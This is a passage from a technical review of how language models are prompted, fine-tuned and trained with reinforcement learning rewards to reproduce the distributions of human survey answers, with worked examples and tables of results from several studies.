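The study tested three models built for particular languages (Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi). None forecast answers as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini, possibly because all three are small.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that role-play can go wrong because a phrase such as "You are a 40-year-old Hispanic man" may steer a model towards text *about* that group, such as a blog post on race, instead of text by its members. The model may also rely on a stereotype of the group.

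Forecasting might also work better because the model has memorized published results. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* checked this for the 2022 GSS by asking three models for each question's published distribution, with instructions to answer only if they recalled it. In all ten runs per question, the models answered that they did not recall it. This is weak evidence against memorization, because a model's report about its own memory may be wrong.

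Small changes in a persona prompt can matter as much as the choice between role-play and forecasting. Suh and colleagues described the same groups to Llama-3-70B in three ways. Presenting the group as the answer to an earlier survey question gave a Wasserstein distance of 0.138 on OpinionQA, and a first-person sentence such as "I currently reside in the South" gave 0.143. "Answer the following question as if you currently reside in the South" gave 0.209, worse than uniform guessing at 0.178. They also tried adding the group's answers to the five most similar training questions and asking for a full distribution, but this gave 0.166, worse than either of the first two prompts.

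### Describing values instead of demographics

Age, gender and country are only indirect clues to what someone thinks. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) describes a person's values directly. Each persona is based on a real WVS respondent's answers to the ten questions that political scientists use to place countries on a map of traditional versus secular and survival versus self-expression values. A language model turns each answer into a sentence beginning with "You", and the ten sentences form the persona.

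The sentences in a persona need careful wording. If a persona includes opposition to homosexuality, a model may give conservative answers on every other topic too. Abels and colleagues therefore asked for sentences that discourage such generalizations, and these worked better than sentences that only stated the view. To simulate Moldova, they sampled Moldovan respondents, built a persona from each, and averaged the model's answer probabilities across the personas.

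They tested this on 35 other WVS questions in ten countries with 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini. For most combinations of model and country, the value personas predicted the national average with less error than a country prompt or demographic personas did. The improvement was largest in countries that models usually predict badly, such as Ghana. Adding nationality helped the demographic personas a lot but the value personas only a little, presumably because the ten answers already contained much of the same information. Describing the ten answers in sentences worked better than giving them to the model as plain examples.

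However, the method needs individual survey answers from the target country, so it can extend an existing survey to new questions but can't describe a society that nobody has surveyed. Some of the test questions are also close to the values in the personas. Knowing someone's view of homosexuality helps a good deal in predicting their view of divorce, for instance, but probably much less in predicting whether they would take a phone call on a bus.

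Even with value personas, the models' answers varied too little. Raising the temperature spreads them out but also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues avoid this by adding a correction. If $p_k$ is the model's probability for option $k$ and $r_k$ is the option's value on the scale, the new probability is

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\,e^{\beta r_k}$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $\beta$ is whatever number restores the original average. Suppose a model gives the five options on a scale 1, 4, 15, 75 and 5%, for an average of 3.8. A temperature of 2 lowers the average to 3.5. The correction restores it to 3.8 with probabilities of about 3, 7, 18, 54 and 19%, and the standard deviation is 0.91 instead of the original 0.64.

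The researchers chose the temperature for each question using people's answers to the other questions. The correction brought the distributions much closer to people's but left the predicted averages unchanged, so it can't repair a wrong average.

### How supervised training works

Prompting changes a model's input, while supervised training changes how the model responds to it. In Suh and colleagues' version, each training example is a cell, such as a Pew question paired with people in the South. The input names the group, gives the question and its lettered options, and ends with "Answer:". The output is the model's probability for each letter. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far these probabilities are from the group's survey answers.

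Suh and colleagues use the KL divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$, where $p$ is people's distribution and $q$ the model's. This order is known as the forward KL. The model computes its probabilities from a raw score $z_k$ for each option, and the slope of this loss $L$ with respect to that score is simply

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = q_k - p_k$$

When asked about using phones on public transport, 75% of Americans answered "generally OK". If the model gives that answer a probability of 0.9, the slope is +0.15 for "generally OK" and −0.15 for "not OK", so the training step lowers the score for "generally OK" and raises the score for "not OK". When the model's probability for "generally OK" reaches 0.75, both slopes are zero and the example has no further effect.

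Adjusting all of a large model's weights takes a lot of computing power, so most of these studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

### Three ways to encode a cell

The survey answers for one cell can enter training in three forms. Suppose 60 of 100 people in a group approve of phone calls on the bus and 40 disapprove.

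- **Commonest answer:** the model trains on one example, with "approve" as the correct answer.
- **One example per respondent:** the model trains on 100 examples, 60 with "approve" and 40 with "disapprove".
- **Full distribution:** the model trains on one example, with 0.6 and 0.4 as the correct probabilities.

Let $q$ be the model's probability of "approve". If the model is trained only on the most common answer, "approve", the loss is $-\ln q$. This loss keeps falling as $q$ rises, so training pushes the model past $q = 0.6$, where it matches the group exactly, and towards complete certainty.

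With one example per respondent, the average loss is

$$-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

This is the average log score, which differs from the forward KL loss for the full distribution only by a constant. The two losses therefore have the same slope everywhere, and both are lowest at a prediction of 0.6. The 40 examples of "disapprove" keep the model from putting all its probability on the other answer. This equivalence between the losses also holds for weighted surveys if researchers multiply each respondent's loss by the survey weight.

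Suh and colleagues compared the encodings by training Llama-2-7B on each. To approximate one example per respondent, they used 50 or 100 examples per cell, with answers in the same proportions as people's answers. The table shows the Wasserstein distance on questions that were not in the training data.

| Encoding | OpinionQA | GSS |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Commonest answer | 0.163 | 0.178 |
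| 50 examples per cell | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| 100 examples per cell | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Full distribution | 0.106 | 0.121 |

Training on the most common answer achieved little. Training on the full distribution did slightly better than training on 100 examples per cell, but Suh and colleagues estimate that rounding the shares to 100 examples causes an error of about 0.005, which is enough to explain the difference. The full distribution's practical advantage is that it needs a hundredth of the examples.

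Training on one example per respondent lets each example include everything the survey recorded about that person. Researchers don't have to choose groups in advance or worry about cells with only ten people. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) trains Qwen3-14B this way, with a respondent's profile and a question as input and the person's actual answer as output. The model still learns a distribution, because people with similar profiles give different answers.

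However, the per-respondent encoding needs enough data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* trained four small models on individual answers from three surveys. With more than about 3,000 examples, the typical variety of the models' answers was within 10% of people's. With very few examples, one model that started with about the right variety lost more than half of it. Survey training also doesn't guarantee variety. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, a model trained on the WVS gave everyone the same answer to one question.

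The direction of the KL divergence matters when the model can't fit every cell exactly. Suppose 90% of one group and 50% of an equally large group approve, and the model can't tell the groups apart. A model trained with forward KL predicts 70% approval, the correct rate for the two groups combined. Reverse KL, which puts the model's distribution first, raises the prediction to 75% because it penalises the model more for giving probability to an answer that few people chose.

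Suh and colleagues also tried training with a Wasserstein loss. On new questions, the model reached about the same Wasserstein distance as with forward KL, but a worse KL divergence. They preferred forward KL, which also works for options without a natural order.

### What training on Pew surveys achieved

For their main experiment, Suh and colleagues trained four models on SubPOP's 3,229 Pew questions, with answers from 22 groups of Americans. They then tested the models on OpinionQA and on SubPOP's GSS questions. The table compares each model before and after training, using the same prompt format. The human floor comes from resampling the survey's respondents.

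| Model | OpinionQA before | OpinionQA after | GSS before | GSS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Human floor | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Training closed 41% of the gap between Llama-3-70B and the human floor on OpinionQA, and 50% on the GSS. Training also mattered more than size, since the trained Llama-2-7B was clearly better than the untrained Llama-3-70B, which is ten times as large. A different organisation runs the GSS, so the improvement there shows that the models had not merely learned Pew's style of question. But both surveys cover American adults and many of the same political and social issues, so these results are not evidence that the training would help with another country.

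After training, the chat version of Llama-2-7B did worse on the GSS than the base version (0.148 compared with 0.121).

The improvement was similar across groups. For Llama-2-7B, training closed between 38% and 54% of the gap for each of the 22 groups on OpinionQA. For groups that were missing from the training data, it closed 43% on average. The distance for people over 65, for example, fell from 0.195 to 0.115. The smallest improvements among the missing groups were 28% for people whose race was recorded as "other" and 30% for Orthodox Christians.

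A model could improve for every group just by moving closer to the average American. To check whether this had happened, Suh and colleagues named one group in the prompt and compared the model's answers with another group's. Among people, the difference in opinion grows with the difference in education. The untrained model did not show this pattern. The trained model showed a similar one, even for education levels it had not trained on, so it was using the group label.

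More training data would help, but slowly. Training on a random quarter of the data gave 72 to 78% of the full improvement. Suh and colleagues extrapolate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to reach a distance of 0.07. That is about 80,000 questions, which Pew would need more than 60 years to ask at the rate of the surveys that supplied the training set, about 20 a year. Other surveys could supply some of these questions sooner, and a newer model might need fewer.

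### Training on individual answers from experiments

Kolluri and colleagues trained their Socrates models on SocSci210, the collection of 210 American social science experiments, using one example per participant. The input contains the participant's demographic profile, the text they saw and a question about it. The output is the participant's answer. Kolluri and colleagues trained on 170 experiments and tested on the other 40.

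They also tried DPO. For each participant, the preferred answer was their own, and the rejected answer came from someone else who saw the same text and answered the same question differently. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B on the 40 new experiments. Accuracy is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the scale.

| Version | Individual accuracy | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
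| Uniform guessing | 61.2% | 0.203 |
| Untrained | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 72.7% | 0.166 |
| Supervised training | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| Supervised training with reasoning | 67.6% | 0.164 |
| DPO | 74.0% | 0.181 |
| Resampled participants | – | 0.125 |

Supervised training gave the best distributions but made individual predictions worse, which is the usual trade-off between the two kinds of score. DPO slightly improved individual accuracy.

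The untrained model got most of the improvement in distance just by reasoning before it answered. Without training, GPT-4o scored 0.174, or 0.161 with five examples in the prompt. So for entirely new experiments, training gave a modest advantage over good prompting. Both GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 are old, and a current model with a forecasting prompt might be a stronger baseline.

The results looked much better when the model had already been trained on part of an experiment. Kolluri and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on three quarters of the experimental conditions, such as different versions of a news story, and tested it on the rest. The distance fell from 0.219 to 0.077, and to 0.063 when the training examples included reasons written by GPT-4o-mini. The distance for resampled participants was 0.090, so the model appeared to do better than people.

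This is less impressive than it sounds because the model had already trained on answers to the same question under other conditions. Most experimental texts change people's answers only a little, so the model could do well by repeating the distribution it had learned, without using the new text. The resampled participants' answers also contain random noise that a model's smoother prediction may avoid. A better test of the simulation would be whether the model predicts how much each text changes people's answers, which the Wasserstein distance does not measure directly.

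The models needed little data, which is useful for researchers with a pilot study. When Kolluri and colleagues trained models on some participants and tested them on others in the same experiments, most of the improvement came from the first 10% of participants.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata et al., 2025) applies the same encoding to laboratory tasks such as gambling and memory tests. Its model, Centaur, is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The loss counts only the words that record a person's choice, so training does not teach the model to reproduce the instructions.

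For participants it had not seen, Centaur's average log score was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the untrained model and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. For a typical choice, Centaur gave the option that the person picked a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for the untrained model. It also improved on logical reasoning tasks, which were absent from its training data. However, Centaur can usually use a participant's earlier choices, whereas a survey model may have only a few demographic traits, so Centaur's success is weak evidence of how well models can learn social norms.

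### Doing better than the training sample

Researchers who already have some answers to a question could use those answers as their estimate, so fitting a model is worthwhile only if it comes closer to the whole population than the sample does. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2025) made this comparison on five surveys from Europe, China and the WVS, drawing between 1,000 and 4,000 respondents per question for training and treating the full survey as the truth.

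Ordinary training on the sample's distributions helped only a little. With Qwen3-32B, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.119, compared with 0.135 for the sample itself. With Llama3-8B it was 0.139, slightly worse than using the sample. (These distances are on a different scale from those of Suh and colleagues.)

Huang and colleagues add a second phase of training, based on how answers change between groups. They define a group by a combination of five or six traits, so many groups are small and their answer distributions are noisy. But the data contain many pairs of groups that differ in a single trait, and the method pools these pairs to estimate how answers change with that trait.

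Suppose a survey asks people to rate their satisfaction with the government from 0 to 10, and it includes 200 rural men over 60 but only 12 urban men over 60. The method ranks the answers in each group from lowest to highest and compares people at the same rank. If urban people across the survey tend to answer one point higher than similar rural people, the method shifts the model's distribution for the rural men up by one point and uses the result as the training target for the urban men. Only the smaller group's prediction changes, because the larger group's is more reliable.

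The second phase reduced the average distance for Qwen3-32B to 0.103 and made the improvement more reliable. Across the five surveys, the full method came closer to the truth than the sample did for 94 to 99% of groups, compared with 48 to 63% for ordinary training. Huang and colleagues estimate that it reduces the number of survey responses needed for the same accuracy by 53 to 69%. But the model added very little when the sample was already large.

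The method assumes that changing a trait has the same effect whatever a person's other traits are. This assumption fails in the earlier example, where 80% of young women and old men approve of a phone call, but only 40% of young men and old women do. Being a woman raises approval by 40 points among the young and lowers it by 40 among the old, so the average effect is zero. The second phase would pull the four groups together and remove a real difference. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes independent traits, but report that the method still worked when traits were correlated.

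They compare their method with prompts and other ways of adapting a model. A comparison with multilevel regression would also be useful. Survey statisticians have long used this method to estimate responses in small groups by drawing on data from similar groups. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how much of the gain comes from the language model's knowledge and how much from pooling the data.

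The same approach helped less with new countries than with new questions. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on one part of the WVS and tested it on unseen questions or countries. The second phase reduced the distance from 0.062 to 0.051 for new questions, but only from 0.067 to 0.062 for new countries. Living in a city may have a different effect in one country than in another.

### Choosing a method

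A researcher who has no survey data, or can't train the model, has to rely on a prompt. Asking the model to forecast the population's answers is a better default than asking it to play a typical citizen. If individual answers to questions about values are available for the population, value personas are probably better still. Each persona requires a separate query, but Abels and colleagues found that the error levelled off after relatively few personas, so the method need not take many queries.

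Training is a better choice than prompting for predicting answers to new questions when a researcher has a large collection of past surveys and access to the model's weights, the internal numbers that training changes. The full-distribution encoding needs only published tables of group answers. Training on individual records makes sense when people's combinations of traits matter or when the data come from experiments. DPO suits a researcher who wants the best guess about each person and doesn't need the right spread of answers. Training on the most common answer is reasonable only when the target is the consensus.

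If the survey has already asked the question, a model is useful only if it improves on the estimates from the sample itself. Distribution Shift Alignment or multilevel regression can do this when there are a few thousand responses and many small groups, but the results of a large representative survey are better than any model's imitation of them.

None of these training studies used ratings of everyday norms. The 90-society survey covers 13,500 combinations of society, behaviour and situation, but has too few ratings of each to train a model on the full distribution of ratings. A model trained on the average ratings might learn the differences between societies that prompts fail to bring out. Only a test on societies left out of training would show whether it had done more than memorize the averages.

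Supervised training is also hard to use for reasoning, because surveys record people's answers but not their reasons. Kolluri and colleagues had another model invent the reasons, but this made the results on new experiments worse. Reinforcement learning can avoid the problem by scoring only the final answer, whatever reasoning the model uses to reach it.

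## Building a reward from survey answers

Reinforcement learning scores each answer separately, which works better for questions with one right answer than for survey questions. If 60% of a group approves of phone calls on the bus, "approve" and "disapprove" are both good answers. The model is wrong only if it gives one of them too often, and detecting that requires more than one answer.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) prove in *Sample What You Say* that a model learns nothing under GRPO if every sampled answer gets the same reward, based on how far the answers' distribution is from people's. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, so equal rewards all become zero. They also tried splitting 256 answers into four sets of 64 and comparing the sets' scores, but an overused answer still earns credit whenever it is in a set that scores well. They used this method to train a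 small Qwen model to draw from distributions such as a biased coin. On most of the training distributions, the median total variation distance started and ended at 0.55.

Another option is to have the model state probabilities, so that a single output can be graded with a log or Brier score. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a related method that rewards a model for answering correctly and for stating its confidence accurately. Training a model to state probabilities produces a forecaster, though, and some researchers want a simulated respondent who gives one answer at a time.

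### Four rewards on one case

Suppose 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10% of people choose options 1 to 5, and the model currently chooses them 0, 10, 80, 10 and 0% of the time. Let $p_k$ be people's share for option $k$, $q_k$ the model's share and $y$ the answer of one respondent. The model can earn the following rewards for answering $k$:

- **Match reward:** $\mathbf{1}[k = y]$, which is 1 for giving the respondent's own answer and 0 otherwise.
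- **Share reward:** $p_k$
- **Log-ratio reward:** $\ln p_k - \ln q_k$
- **Difference reward:** $p_k - q_k$

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's share | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Model's share | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Share reward | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Log-ratio reward | infinite | +0.69 | −0.69 | +0.69 | infinite |
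| Difference reward | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.40 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The match reward depends on which respondent the model is simulating. If the model can't tell respondents apart, the match reward has the same average as the share reward but also varies by chance. Option 3 is right for 40% of respondents, so a model that always chooses it earns an average of 0.40 from either reward. The current model earns 0.36, and a model that matched people's distribution would earn only 0.26. Both rewards therefore favour the most common answer, as exact match does. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, a share reward raised accuracy but cut the dispersion ratio to 0.21.

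The model's own habits speed up the collapse. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that, under idealised training, the ratio between the model's shares for answers $i$ and $j$ changes as

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{q_i}{q_j} = q_i a_i - q_j a_j$$

where $a$ is an answer's reward minus the model's average reward. With the share reward, this gives $0.8 \times 0.04 = 0.032$ for option 3 and $0.1 \times (-0.16) = -0.016$ for option 2, so option 3 pulls further ahead. If two answers were equally popular among people and more popular than the rest, the one that the model already gave more often would grow faster.

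To fix this, Sinha and colleagues divide the reward by the model's own share. With the share reward, this gives $p_k/q_k$, or 0.5 for option 3 and 2 for option 2. Training then settles at people's distribution. The average update is the same as in supervised training with the forward KL loss, which raises each option's score by $p_k - q_k$. They tested the idea on puzzles and molecule design, not on surveys.

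*Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) uses a match reward that falls smoothly as the model's answer moves away from the respondent's. This suits ordered options, but it doesn't restore variety to the model's answers. If the reward falls in proportion to the distance, the highest expected reward comes from always giving the median answer.

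The log-ratio reward depends on the model's current answer shares. Option 3 gets a negative reward because the model gives it twice as often as people do, and option 2 gets a positive one because the model gives it half as often. The rewards are all zero only when the model's shares match people's. The average reward over the model's answers is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so, like that loss, it underrates less common answers when the model can't tell groups apart.

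Subtracting the model's own share is essential. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) analyses a reward of $\ln p_k$ alone, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best model under this rule gives each answer in proportion to its starting share times its target share. In the example, the resulting shares are 0, 6, 89, 6 and 0%, which are more lopsided than before training. A weaker penalty would make them even more lopsided.

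The difference reward is also equal across answers only when the model's shares match the survey's. Arabi and colleagues prove that, before GRPO subtracts the group average, the average update from twice this reward is a gradient descent step on the squared distance between the two sets of shares. The reward always lies between −1 and 1, so no single answer can dominate an update. But it does little for rare answers, since an option gets a reward of only +0.01 when 1% of people choose it and the model never does.

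The size of the reward matters, not only its sign. When Arabi and colleagues kept only the sign, training worked about as well on most distributions but failed on those with many rare answers, where the median total variation distance ended at 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the full reward. With 64 samples, the sign alone encourages an answer that should appear 0.1% of the time until it appears about 1.1% of the time.

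For ordered options, Ma and colleagues use the cumulative shares $F$:

$$R(k) = \sum_{j \ge k}\big(F_p(j) - F_q(j)\big)$$

In the example, options 1 to 5 receive rewards of 0, −0.1, −0.3, −0.1 and 0. Only the differences between these rewards matter under GRPO. The plain difference reward is the same for all four neglected options, whereas this one is highest for options 1 and 5, because moving probability to them widens the model's distribution fastest.

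Arabi and colleagues also tested the difference reward on opinion data from GlobalOpinionQA. The prompt stated how people in a country had answered, and the model had to sample one answer from that distribution. After training, the total variation distance was only 0.03 to 0.04 above that of a perfect sampler, compared with 0.25 for the best temperature setting. This shows that the reward can teach a model to sample from a distribution given in the prompt. A harder test left out the distribution, so the model had to infer it from context such as the respondent's country. Training still removed 56 to 69% of the excess distance, but that range also covers an easier task about drawing balls from an urn.

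### One model for each voter

The match reward makes sense when the model is meant to be one person. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss election candidates, six German parties and 21 American voters. The prompt named only the country, so the model had to learn everything else about the person from his or her answers to the training questions, 48 for a Swiss candidate and 67 for an American. The tests used 12 other questions, or 30 for the German parties.

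Each model wrote a short line of reasoning and then an answer. It earned 1 point for matching the recorded answer and up to 1 point for formatting its reasoning and answer correctly. It lost 0.01 points for each token by which the reasoning missed a target length. Before this stage, most of the models had supervised training on arguments. For the Swiss and American questions, another language model wrote these arguments for both sides.

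The table shows macro F1 scores, where higher is better.

| Model and training | Swiss candidates | German parties | American voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 63.4 | 49.0 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised then reward | 66.9 | 52.5 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, supervised | 61.1 | 42.9 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, supervised then reward | 65.1 | 49.4 | 38.4 |
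| Magistral 24B, supervised | 67.6 | 51.9 | 39.2 |
| Magistral 24B, supervised then reward | 70.7 | 53.2 | 45.4 |

Adding the reward stage after supervised training improved eight of the nine results by 1 to 6 points. Using the reward alone was worse than supervised training alone in eight of the nine. The supervised models also wrote out their reasons, so the table mainly shows the effect of adding the reward, although the paper's title attributes the improvement to reasoning.

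The reward does not measure whether the model's reasons match the respondent's. For example, one American respondent agreed that unequal chances in life are not a big problem. The untrained model disagreed and argued for equal opportunity, while the trained model agreed and argued that some inequality encourages hard work. The respondent may think that too, but the survey recorded only the answer.

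The models were worst at predicting neutral answers, which right-leaning Americans gave more often. Removing those answers raised the scores for all groups but did not close the gap between left and right. To test whether the base model's political leaning caused the gap, Berdoz and colleagues reversed every Swiss candidate's answers and retrained the models. Right-wing candidates became easier to predict and left-wing ones harder, so the leaning probably plays a part. But the reversed right-wing candidates were still harder to predict than the left-wing ones had been originally, so the leaning may not be the whole explanation. The result is tentative because the test used only three candidates per party and 12 questions each.

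Training a separate model for each person in a national sample would take far too much compute. A shared model has to work from a description of the respondent, so the match reward again tends to favour the most common answer among people who fit that description.

### Matching how answers shift

Luo and colleagues compare their own method, ACE-Align, with a share reward, a log-ratio reward and several supervised methods. Their data cover 14 countries on five continents, with personas built from gender, education, type of residence and marital status. They train on the WVS and test on the ISSP or, for Egypt, Ethiopia and Nigeria, on held-back WVS answers. They multiply the score Liu and colleagues used by 100, so a perfect match scores 100 and one point equals 0.04 of a step on a five-point question.

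The table gives averages over the 14 countries for personas with a country and one other attribute. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, trains a second model to estimate the expected reward instead of using the group average as GRPO does.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 81.25 | 78.33 |
| PPO with share reward | 80.42 | 76.16 |
| DPO, more common answer preferred | 81.56 | 77.84 |
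| GRPO with log-ratio reward | 83.85 | 77.90 |
| SimLLM, a supervised method | 84.49 | – |
| Commonest answer only | 80.30 | 79.51 |
| Shifts only | 82.68 | 82.11 |
| ACE-Align | 85.87 | 83.54 |

The share reward made both models worse, as the worked example suggested. The log-ratio reward helped Llama but not Qwen. Luo and colleagues changed both the reward and the training algorithm, so the gap between the PPO and GRPO rows can't be attributed to the reward alone.

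Llama's gain from the log-ratio reward is also very uneven. For personas with two attributes, it averages 9.4 points in the three African countries and only 0.4 points in the other eleven. The African countries started with the lowest scores, so they had the most room to improve, but they were also the only ones whose training and test data came from the same survey. With ACE-Align, the gains are 8.4 and 3.5 points, so its advantage over the log-ratio reward comes entirely from the countries tested on a different survey.

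ACE-Align doesn't use a reward. It reads the probability of each option from the model, as in supervised training, and looks at what happens when one attribute of the persona changes, as between the rural and urban German men mentioned earlier. For each option $k$, let $\Delta F(k)$ be the change in the share of answers at $k$ or below. With $K$ options, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\Delta F_{\text{model}}(k) - \Delta F_{\text{people}}(k)\big|$$

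Suppose 50% of rural men and 60% of urban men approve of a phone call on the bus, while the model predicts 80% and 82%. People's answers shift by 10 points and the model's by 2. Training on the shift alone would widen the model's gap to 10 points, but predictions of 80% and 90% would earn the same reward as 50% and 60%. Luo and colleagues therefore train first on the most common answer in each cell, to bring the predictions close to the right level, and then on the shifts. For Llama, the first stage alone lowered the score but was a useful starting point for the second.

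The method's name stands for "attribute causal effect", but the shifts are not causal effects in the world, as Luo and colleagues say themselves. Nobody assigned the respondents to a city or a marital status. Unmarried people are younger on average, and age is not one of the four attributes, so the measured shift for marriage includes some of the effect of age. A model could learn to make a persona stricter about phone calls once it is married, even though getting married may not change people's views on them. Luo and colleagues do control the prompt. As a check, they changed the persona's education, which moved the untrained model's answers six to eight times as far as changing an irrelevant detail such as "Respondent A" to "Respondent B". The model was therefore reacting to education in particular, though not necessarily in the right direction.

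ACE-Align beat the untrained model in all 14 countries, and the improvement held for personas with up to four attributes and for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For personas with one attribute, it led the best alternatives, GRPO and SimLLM, by 2.0 and 1.4 points, but neither difference was significant at the 5% level after correction for the study's 36 comparisons.

### Keeping a count for each group

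Ma and colleagues combine the match reward with the difference reward in a method called Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards. They aim to train one model that gets individual answers, distributions and group differences right.

Each prompt gives up to 12 traits of a real member of Pew's panel. The model, Qwen3-4B, reasons and answers eight times. For example, if the member is a Republican woman from the South, the eight answers count towards the model's answer shares in each of her groups. The program then picks one of her groups at random. The reward for each answer is the share of people in that group who chose it minus the model's share for the same answer in that group.

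A training batch contains only 16 prompts and there are 174 questions, so two respondents seldom answer the same question in one batch. The program therefore keeps a running average for every combination of question and group:

$$\bar f_{\text{new}} = 0.8\,\bar f_{\text{old}} + 0.2\,f_{\text{batch}}$$

Ma and colleagues compare this with the match reward alone, with supervised training on group distributions, and with a baseline that draws everyone's answers from the population-wide distribution. They test on new respondents and on 65 new questions. Divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (lower is better), and DPC is the distinctive profile correlation (higher is better). The figures for the trained models are averages of three runs.

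| Method | Accuracy | Divergence | DPC | Accuracy, new questions | Divergence, new questions | DPC, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 46.4% | 0.007 | 0.00 | 51.3% | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Untrained | 39.9% | 0.169 | 0.22 | 51.5% | 0.120 | 0.23 |
| Supervised, distributions | 47.2% | 0.008 | 0.08 | 45.9% | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| Match reward | 51.6% | 0.104 | 0.30 | 53.5% | 0.103 | 0.31 |
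| Match and difference rewards | 52.4% | 0.068 | 0.33 | 53.1% | 0.088 | 0.33 |

Adding the difference reward lowered the divergence by about a third on the familiar questions and by 15% on the new ones. The small changes in accuracy are within the variation between runs. The divergence fell in every demographic group. The correlation for group differences improved less consistently, rising in 36 of 55 groups on the familiar questions and 35 of 54 on the new ones. It fell for all four age groups on the new questions.

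One survey question asks how much the ease of buying guns legally contributes to gun violence. Among human respondents, 52% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans answered "a great deal". The model trained on both rewards gave 51% for Democrats and 25% for Republicans. The model trained on the match reward alone gave 46% and 50%, incorrectly placing Republicans above Democrats. Ma and colleagues chose this question as an illustration, and the test included only about 30 respondents from each party.

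The supervised model had much the same fault as the whole-population baseline. On familiar questions, its divergence was almost as low as the baseline's, but its correlation with real group differences was well below the untrained model's. It had learned to predict roughly how Americans answer each question but had lost most of its ability to predict how groups differ.

This isn't necessarily true of all training on distributions. The prompt in this experiment listed a respondent's whole profile, but the target was the distribution of one of her groups, picked at random. For the Republican woman from the South, the target was the Republican distribution about one time in twelve. If 13% of Republicans and 33% of each of her other groups chose an answer, the best prediction for her profile would be about 31%, and the party difference would nearly vanish. Suh and colleagues named a single group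 in the prompt and trained on that group's answers, and their model learned to use the group label.

The difference reward also picks a group at random, so it has the same problem. The match reward doesn't, because it uses the woman's own answer, and it reached a correlation of 0.30 on its own. Much of the combined method's ability to tell groups apart therefore seems to come from predicting individuals.

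These results come from one dataset and one model with four billion parameters. The new questions came from the same panel as the training data, so the experiment does not test whether the results hold for other countries or populations. Ma and colleagues did not vary the weights of the rewards, and they matched only groups defined by one trait at a time. The accuracy figures also lack a baseline that always gives the most common answer. It would have done better than random draws from the whole population's distribution, which are right 46% of the time.

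### Settings that change the result

**Group size.** The log-ratio and difference rewards require an estimate of how often the model gives each answer. If it gives an answer 40% of the time, an estimate from eight sampled answers has a standard error of 17 percentage points, compared with 6 for 64 sampled answers. Subtracting the group average, as GRPO does, adds a slight pull towards fewer distinct answers. Arabi and colleagues show that for the difference reward this pull shifts the point where training settles by at most $1/(G-2)$ in total variation distance, where $G$ is the number of sampled answers. This bound is 0.016 for 64 answers and 0.17 for eight.

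The answers in a small group are also fairly likely to be all the same, and such a group provides no training signal for GRPO. If the model has an 80% chance of giving option 3, this happens in 17% of groups of eight. At 95%, it happens in two thirds of groups, so a model is hardest to repair when it has nearly collapsed.

The running average used by Ma and colleagues is a low-compute substitute for large groups. With a weight of 0.2 on the newest batch, it is about as steady as an average over nine visits to the same question and group. But it lags behind the model, which keeps changing.

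When Arabi and colleagues calculate the reward for an answer, they leave that answer out of the model's share, because counting it would push the model further towards giving fewer distinct answers. Suppose 10% of people choose option 1 and the model gives it once in eight tries. If that answer counts, the model's share is 12.5% and the difference reward is −0.025. If it is left out, the share among the other seven answers is zero and the reward is +0.10.

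GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This is unhelpful when the model's answers nearly match the survey's, because rewards may then differ by only 0.02 and the division scales these small differences up into full-sized updates. Arabi and colleagues omit this step, but Ma and colleagues keep it.

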